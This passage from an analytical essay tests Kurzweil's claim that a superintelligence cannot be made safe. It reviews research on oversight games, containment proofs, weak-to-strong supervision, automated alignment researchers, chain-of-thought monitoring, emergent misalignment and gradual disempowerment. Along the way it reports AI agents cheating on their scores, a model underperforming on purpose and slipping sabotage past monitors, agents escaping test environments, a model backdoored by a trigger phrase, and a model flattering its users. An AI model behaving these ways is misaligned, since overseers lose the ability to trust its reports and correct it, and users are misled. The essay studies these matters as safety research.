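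Kurzweil could fairly reply that the real world has no such fixed rules, and that a strong AI could look for moves its guards hadn't thought of, such as persuading one of them to cooperate. Engels and colleagues also tried four contests that were more open, in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one that tries to defeat it. The stronger model might hide a flaw in a computer program or play an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in eleven games. Their estimates allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent in a debating game, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent with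 the hidden flaws and 9.4 per cent in the escape game. The rates were lower still against stronger opponents.

The weaker side sometimes wins these contests, so "always" is too strong. But an overseer that fails nine times in ten is a poor safeguard, and Kurzweil's argument would be only slightly weaker if he wrote "nearly always, once the gap is wide enough". It is much harder to say whether that is true outside games. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, a model that can role-play an escape may not be able to carry one out.

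### A proof about containment

Some computer scientists have tried to prove something close to Kurzweil's claim. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that limits on computation itself make a superintelligence impossible to contain. The paper counts a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act.

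Their proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

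Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, someone could write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful to people. HaltHarm would harm people if and only if T stops on I, so using the detector to check HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops, without anyone having to run HaltHarm. Since no program can determine this for every T and I, no program can be a perfect harm detector. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, and that at least one of the things it can do would harm people.

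The proof shows that no general procedure can correctly classify every combination of program and input as harmful or harmless. In the published abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues call "total containment" impossible, which does not rule out partial containment.

The proof doesn't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. The paper's 2016 preprint contains an unintended example, the busy beaver, which is the simple computing machine of a given size that writes the most marks before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known machine with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all and proved that the best known machine was the five-state busy beaver, though the general problem remains undecidable.

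A checker can also avoid the problem by approving only the programs it can show to be harmless and blocking everything else, including any program it is still analysing after an hour. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that a containment algorithm might be unusable because people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI. A time limit removes that uncertainty, but the checker will then block some harmless programs. Such a checker doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, though a nervous operator might accept it.

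The proof also applies regardless of any gap in intelligence. It covers word processors as well as superintelligent machines, and a superintelligence couldn't build a perfect harm detector any more than people could. This is awkward for Kurzweil, because no amount of intelligence can overcome the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, but their theorem doesn't settle that question.

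Engineers can also choose what to build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AIs only from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every AI to stop after a finite time. Similarly, a programmer can see that a loop that counts to ten will end, even though no procedure can determine whether a loop ends for every possible loop.

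Alfonseca and colleagues had considered proofs of this kind and thought them useless for superintelligence. Such proofs work for restricted programs, including some that schedule trains. They thought a machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty could not stay within those restrictions, because it has to take in the state of the world. They may well be right, but this is an engineering judgment. Even if Melo and colleagues' method works, somebody still has to define mathematically what counts as aligned, which is the difficulty Goertzel raised about provable friendliness.

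*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any formal system rich enough to describe such a machine, some facts about its safety could be true but unprovable. This is a serious problem for an inspector who has to certify whatever machine a company delivers, but less of one for a designer, who can reject a machine whose safety she can't prove and look for another. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, also concludes that the impossibility argument doesn't rule out practical work on AI safety.

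### Yampolskiy's case against building it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and Sotala's co-author on the 2015 survey, extends the argument beyond containment. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complains that safety researchers assume the control problem has a solution. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but he had found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. He draws on several fields to argue that it is unsolvable, and thinks the most people can hope for is "Safer AI" rather than complete safety.

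Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling Friendly AI impossible, as claims like Kurzweil's do, means generalising about every possible design for a mind. That includes human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that". Kurzweil's statement on page 424 falls into the second category, whereas Yampolskiy set out to provide proofs where he could.

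Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control the easier cases too. This focus is sensible when looking for a solution but risky when arguing for impossibility, because the easier cases may be possible even if the hardest is not. Yampolskiy accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, but he replies that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case.

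Yampolskiy's standard of success is also very strict. He writes that where existential risk is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety", which is open to the same objection as Kurzweil's step from "imperfect" to "unworkable". He defines the problem as keeping humanity "safely in control" while it benefits from a superior intelligence. A machine that took good care of people without obeying them would fail that test but could still be friendly. Kurzweil's claim was about friendliness, so Yampolskiy could be right about control without proving Kurzweil right.

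Yampolskiy has concluded that people should not build superintelligence and should keep to narrower systems. Kurzweil opposed a ban, although he started from a similar premise, which weakens his case. But a ban would still have to work, and Yampolskiy's remark that technology will force people to face the hardest case is hard to reconcile with the hope that they can avoid building superintelligence.

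### Weak teachers and strong students

Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricting what a superintelligence can do is at best a temporary measure, and thinks designers probably have to build in good motives from the start. Nobody can yet test whether people could do this for a machine far smarter than themselves, but since 2023 researchers have studied a substitute, with a weak AI model in place of the people.

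Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large experiments of this kind at OpenAI. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

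PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60, the student trained on its answers scores 70, and the same student would have scored 80 if trained on correct answers, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. They think the method works because a large model has already learned a great deal in its original training, so the teacher only has to indicate which task to do, without explaining how to do it.

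That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to shape a greater intelligence, but the students did less well on the other tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, and for a given teacher the PGR fell as the student grew. The results were worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, the task closest to teaching a machine what people want. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train a model. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would not be enough to align superhuman models.

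They also found that when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar result mathematically. The main limits come from the weak teacher's quality and the training objective, and the student does better if training stops before it fits the teacher too closely.

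### Critics for a weak judge

A weak supervisor may do better with help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one strong model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and argue for it. A second copy, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model read the exchange and judged whether the answer was right. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5 per cent of the logic problems alone, and the judge only 12.5 per cent.

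Hearing from the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge handles right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, and a single critique worked about as well as a longer debate. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the criticism for itself. They warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

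The judge can therefore be much weaker than the model it supervises, as long as it can check a specific objection. Similarly, a patient who couldn't diagnose herself may still follow a second doctor's explanation of what the first one missed. But the second doctor has to be honest, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a strong model's work, and the strong model revises it. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction for revision, not solve the problem or grade the answer. The critiques improved strong models' performance on tests of reasoning and alignment, though the results depended heavily on their quality.

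### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tried having AI do the safety research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment that used the same measure as Burns and colleagues. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on new mathematics tasks and 47 per cent on new coding tasks. However, it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 4.

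Some of the copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but they show that a clever researcher may improve the score without solving the problem.

In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in smaller models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, here meaning agreeing with a user who is wrong. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and used the score to choose its next attempt. The score was the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed, combined across several tests. A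 method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. For all ten kinds, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

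Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and worked on seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The setup favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

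Most of the study tests the reverse of Kurzweil's question, with Claude Opus 4.8 correcting small models that are far less capable. In one early experiment, however, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. A weaker system had improved the behaviour of a stronger one, at least on the ten problems in the test. But the two models score 156 and 158 on the researchers' capability index, a much smaller gap than the one Kurzweil had in mind.

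The agents also had tests that showed when they had succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers research for which no such test exists, such as judging whether a new AI is safe enough to release. People may approve this work despite systematic errors, and developers might then release a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the automated researchers need to do such work reliably the first time, which is close to Yudkowsky's old requirement for the AI itself.

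### Reading the machine's reasoning

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, partly by having another copy of Claude read the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Anthropic thinks this monitor probably caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but warns that future models might not.

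A month later OpenAI reported a change in that direction. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

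This is some of the best recent evidence for Kurzweil's view of barriers, since a more capable model got better at evading a safeguard. But most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and by OpenAI's measurements Astra was also less inclined to break the rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

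Taken at face value, these results suggest that motivational design was improving while one form of containment was getting worse. But people need to observe a machine to learn its motives. If a model can hide its reasoning and underperform on purpose, a good score on an alignment test is weaker evidence that it is aligned. AI agents also escaped the environments where developers were testing them several times in 2026, so some barriers have already failed against machines well short of superintelligence.

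### A wider gap

Neither the successes nor the failures show what would happen with a superintelligence. A better barrier might have held where one failed, and a successful experiment covers only the capability gap that the researchers tested. The trends also conflict. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess, while oversight in Engels and colleagues' games succeeded less often as the opponents grew stronger.

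The experiments also differ from the real problem in ways that could make success look too easy. Researchers can score a student because they already have the correct answers, but nobody may have them for a superintelligence's work. Burns and colleagues add that their models had learned from text written by humans, who are better at these tasks than the weak teachers, so the models already had the knowledge the teachers needed to draw out. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to understand people very well, and such a model might learn to give whatever answer a human supervisor would approve. The students in 2023 had less opportunity to imitate their teachers in this way, and nothing in their training encouraged them to resist.

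People may not have to supervise a far more intelligent model directly, though. Burns and colleagues tried having each model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. This clearly helped on chess, but only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Every step in such a chain also has to succeed. If each of ten steps independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time, and raising that to 99 per cent would require each step to work about 99.9 per cent of the time. Still, if strong AI arrives in small steps, as Kurzweil expected, a chain would be much easier to build, and engineers would have a better chance than he argued.

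## Do society's values reach AI through an open market?

Kurzweil expected AI to pick up good values from the society around it, rather than from engineers using each model to supervise the next. He thought AI would inherit those values because engineers would copy the human brain and people would then merge with the result. Buyers would also select for them, because each new step would have to win acceptance in the market. Two decades later, there is a fair amount of evidence about both processes, although AI has not developed quite as he expected.

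### Brains, implants and text

In chapter 8 Kurzweil wrote that people in the 2020s would have software running in their bodies and brains. This is now true of a small number of patients. China's medical regulator registered a device called NEO in March 2026, and on 13 July a hospital in Shanghai implanted it in a man who had lost much of the use of his hands in a car accident ten years before. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, calls this the first commercial implant of a regulator-approved invasive brain–computer interface.

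NEO is about the size of a coin and sits outside the brain's outer membrane. It picks up the signals the brain produces when the patient tries to grasp something, and software turns them into commands for an air-powered glove. People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* describes a trial participant who learned to pick up a cup and drink by himself. According to Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek news report that draws on Bloomberg, NEO's makers had tested it in 36 patients, and the approval covers only people who still have some use of their upper arms.

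Elon Musk's company Neuralink puts its electrodes inside the brain. According to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a healthy person with a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information a second, and several of Neuralink's participants have matched that. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining that each finger stands for a letter. No regulator had approved the device by the end of October 2026. In November the American regulator let the company start a more advanced stage of testing, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Just over thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then. A rival, Paradromics (2026), reports that its first long-term participant, who received an implant in June, can now make phone calls in a synthesised voice.

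These devices greatly help the people who have them, but they don't merge anyone with an AI. They read signals related to movement or speech and pass them to a machine as commands. They add nothing to the patient's reasoning, and a computer doesn't acquire a patient's values because she can move its cursor by thinking. Kurzweil may still be right about the 2030s, but so far AI has become far more capable without the merger that he expected to make it share human values.

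Engineers got there without scanning the brain. They train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of which people wrote, and then tune it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tunes ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or earlier models. The model then answers many prompts, the company scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

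Kurzweil could claim some credit for predicting that AI would reflect the society that built it, since a machine trained on much of what a society has written seems likely to do so. Text may even be a better source of that society's values than the brain, because libraries are full of arguments about issues like free speech, which a newborn's brain has no opinion about.

They are also full of arguments against it. Human writing includes racist pamphlets, interrogation manuals and the memoirs of people who enjoyed killing, and a model that has only learned to predict text can continue any of these. It has learned what tolerance and cruelty are, and how tolerant and cruel people write. Training on this text therefore lets the model express a wide range of values, and tuning makes some of them much more likely than others.

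Tuning is technical work. Engineers choose the example answers, decide what to score and adjust how much each score counts. So the limited success of today's models doesn't support Kurzweil's view that society's values will do what engineering can't. It only partly supports the early Friendly AI programme, because no team worked out a theory of friendliness before building the machine. The engineers started with a model that had already learned a great deal about what people care about, which is roughly what Kurzweil hoped for, and then tuned it to behave as they wanted.

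There is also less and less reason to equate the training text with society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes Sydney, a character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on all of this. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, but nobody chose Sydney as an example for later models.

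### The values that models express

The largest study of the values that AI models express comes from Anthropic. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025 and removed the purely factual ones, which left about 308,000. They then used a Claude model to identify the values expressed in Claude's answers. It found 3,307 distinct values, most commonly helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

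Those are the values of a good employee. They overlap a little with the values Kurzweil wanted society to foster, mostly in respect for knowledge, but they better fit Anthropic's aim of making Claude helpful, honest and harmless. Society may well approve of that aim, but Anthropic didn't have to consult it, and another company could take a model trained on much the same text and tune it to be rude and partisan.

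Claude's values also varied with the subject and the user. It tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about their relationships, and accuracy when they asked about disputed history. It strongly supported the values the user expressed in 28.2 per cent of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent, and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent, often when a user wanted something unethical. Kurzweil didn't discuss this sort of inheritance, in which the machine takes on the outlook of whoever is talking to it. It works well when the user is decent, but when the user is cruel, safety depends on Claude resisting, and that resistance probably comes more from Anthropic's tuning than from the user's society.

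The study is limited because Anthropic used its own product to examine its own product, and because it looked at ordinary conversations, where Claude could say the right thing without having to give anything up. For *Utility Engineering*, published two months earlier, in February 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and worked out how much weight each model gave to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, as though they had something like settled preferences. Some of these preferences were ugly, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

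Few Americans or Japanese people would endorse that value, OpenAI surely didn't intend it, and no customer asked for it. A forced choice on paper may be a poor guide to what a model would do, since small changes of wording can change the answers. But if the result is even roughly right, a model can pick up a preference from its training that hardly anyone in the society holds, and buyers won't discover it through ordinary use.

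Mazeika and colleagues then retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions it hadn't been trained on. An assembly is one answer to the objection that the phrase "our values" hides much disagreement about what they are, and to Hibbard's question of whose values AI would reflect. Somebody would still have to decide who sits in the assembly, and engineers would have to build its decisions into the AI.

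### Narrow training with broad effects

Further tuning can remove the good behaviour that earlier tuning produced. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code. Each example contained a security flaw that the model in the example didn't tell the user about. The training data contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of these, it gave a harmful or hostile answer about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Its answers included malicious advice to people who asked for help and the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

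In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer-security class. That copy gave hardly any hostile answers, so the insecure code wasn't enough by itself to cause them. The first copy seems to have given hostile answers because it was learning to harm someone who trusted it.

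One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of character would do such a thing, and the training made it more like that character in general. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported some evidence for this in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They examined the internal activity of models that had gone bad in this way and found a pattern they called a toxic persona. In ordinary text, the same pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. They also found that training a model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to undo the change.

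So the model had learned villainous characters from society along with all the others, and narrow training could bring them out. In a way this supports Kurzweil. The link between betraying a user over some code and wanting to enslave humanity is a human idea about character, which the model could have got only from people. The same link should also help engineers, because narrow training in decency might spread too. But good values in a society don't guarantee good values in the machine, since even people in a very tolerant society write about murderers, and the model learns from what they write.

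Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the same narrow training makes a model behave much worse on some questions than on others. They looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well while doing less damage elsewhere, but didn't find a convincing one. They could partly predict which questions would go badly from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so some of the weakness seems to have been present, unnoticed, when the model was still behaving well.

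Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It behaved badly only when the phrase was present. A customer who didn't know the phrase could have used the model for months without any complaint.

### When buyers select for safety

That last model would have passed Kurzweil's market test, which depends on buyers finding out what is wrong. Buyers' choices generally push companies towards safer products when people can see the harm and trace it to the product, the harm falls on the person who decides whether to buy, and it comes early enough for the company to fix the problem.

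Sour milk meets all these conditions, and shops that sell it soon stop. Cigarettes harm the person who buys them, but the harm takes decades to appear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry used those decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Leaded petrol mostly harmed people other than the driver, so drivers had little reason to pay more for unleaded. In both cases the market gave customers what they wanted, and governments had to deal with the harm.

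AI products can fail in any of these ways. If a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe, she will find out when she cooks it. If she uses it to write a thousand fake reviews, she may be pleased with it, because the harm falls on other people. A model that behaves well only while people can check its work would show no fault until it was too late. The existential harms that worried Kurzweil most would leave no customers to complain. Buyers also need alternatives, which they may not have if one company dominates or if every company has trained its models in the same way.

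Markets therefore seem likely to remove the faults that annoy people, but much less likely to remove those that please them or harm somebody else. This is still useful, but Kurzweil came close to mistakenly concluding from it that a product people have accepted embodies their values.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested this more or less by accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people, agreeing with their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

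Users' approval had helped cause the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on whether people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, while users score the flattering one 3 points higher. If users' clicks have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's advantage is

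2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w.

When w is 0.2, the candid answer scores one point higher and training encourages candour, but when w is 0.5, it scores half a point lower and training encourages flattery. The switch happens at 0.4, and the model's other abilities don't change dramatically on either side of it.

OpenAI also tried the new model on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the model, giving the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

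This is a nearly pure example of market acceptance. A company offered people a product, measured whether they liked it, and went ahead because they did. The product passed this market test with a fault that the company was supposed to avoid under its own written standards.

What happened next is more favorable to Kurzweil. Within days of the release, people were complaining in public. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the controversy, and the programmer Simon Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it (Willison, 2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A closed team that trusted its own tests might have taken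 much longer to notice the problem.

However, the fault was corrected because people complained, not because they took their business elsewhere. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses voice and exit. Kurzweil's argument mostly concerns exit. OpenAI's account mentions no loss of customers, and the update had been out for only three days, so few people would have had time to leave. Some of the people who objected may not have been flattered themselves. Flattery is much easier to see in someone else's conversation, and anyone enjoying it had no reason to object.

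The case was also an easy one by the three conditions. The fault was easy to see once people compared notes, and much of the harm fell on users. OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers, so it could withdraw it overnight, which it could not have done with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use. Someone who wants encouragement today may wish next year that she had heard something else. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

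Some evidence suggests that this problem is not limited to one update. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, replacing their judgement about what matters or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but that is still a lot of people when millions are talking to AI. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

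OpenAI's remedy was partly to rely less on users' ratings. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to its testers' impressions even when users' ratings look good. The company learned from public complaints that something was wrong, and then engineers had to work out what it was and how to measure it.

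### How gradual adoption could erode human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that customers might lose influence over AI even if every update is an improvement, so a company's ability to withdraw a bad update would not prevent this. Their argument bears on Kurzweil's claim more directly than most warnings about AI do, because they accept nearly all of his premises. In their scenario, humanity ends up powerless even though AI advances in small steps, many companies build it, people adopt it willingly, and no machine plots against anyone.

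Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that the systems can't run without people. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs living believers. This limits how badly the systems can treat the people they depend on. That limit is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

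AI could remove that limit. A firm whose managers insist on checking every decision will lose to a firm that lets AI decide faster. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the total. Most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and most people lose their say in the market that Kurzweil wanted to rely on.

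This can happen without people becoming poorer. Suppose humans direct all spending in an economy of size 100. The economy then grows to 1,000, human spending doubles to 200, and AI systems direct the rest. Everyone is twice as rich, but the human share of economic decisions has fallen from 100 per cent to 20. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Joy had found much the same prospect in Moravec's writing about robot industries.

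Governments might change in a similar way. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive, and if machines staffed its police and army, it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but ministers would rely on AI's answers about which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

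Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another, for instance by having the government redistribute the profits of AI, may only move the problem. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state for their income and have lost their economic leverage over it. Companies that profit from AI can meanwhile use their money to influence elections and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues think all of this could happen even while each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Aligning individual machines with their users would not be enough, and neither would Kurzweil's market test, because each purchase really would benefit the buyer. They see the harmlessness of each small step as a danger, whereas Kurzweil had used it as an argument against relinquishment.

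### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the fullest reply. It points out that wages are not the only source of income. If people own the machines, they get the income the machines produce. Competition doesn't require an AI to own anything, since an owner can let it run her business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Even if AIs did earn wages, they could multiply so cheaply that competition would drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would then still decide what gets made, including what sort of books and films.

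This seems right but incomplete, and it is a real gap in the original argument. But the author acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and expects wealth and power to become far more concentrated. For Kurzweil that is nearly as bad, because a market in which a few thousand owners do most of the buying would reflect their values rather than widespread ones.

The essay also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves gradually lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, their own AIs would give them excellent advice, and they could agree to stop. The author guesses that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. That is a guess, but it would take a rather specific story to explain why leaders who can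 see the danger and are able to avoid it would fail to do so.

Another objection in the essay, which is close to Kurzweil's own thinking, is that it may be sensible to wait. A sudden takeover leaves no time to react, but a gradual loss of influence gives people years to study the problem with better tools than they have now. However, people need influence to respond, and they would be losing it. Advice from a wise AI also helps less if anyone who acts on it alone would be put at a disadvantage. This doesn't show that people would be helpless, but it is a reason to start early on the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues want, such as how many large corporate decisions AI makes.

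All these replies rely on AI that tells its owners the truth and serves their interests. The author acknowledges this, and finds the danger far more convincing if alignment is only half solved. In the essay's scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI products that flatter their users a little more subtly each year. People come to prefer assistants that play down the risks, and treat anyone who objects as a scold. Companies that invest in truthfulness lose sales. After April 2025, this is not hard to imagine. Good technical work on honesty would prevent it, but in this case Kurzweil's market would discourage that work.

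*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, whatever happens to jobs. They do have that power in law, and while it lasts it is a much stronger safeguard than their spending, because a vote doesn't depend on the voter's income. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will have less need to pay attention to election results even if elections continue, and a legal right to vote doesn't address that concern.

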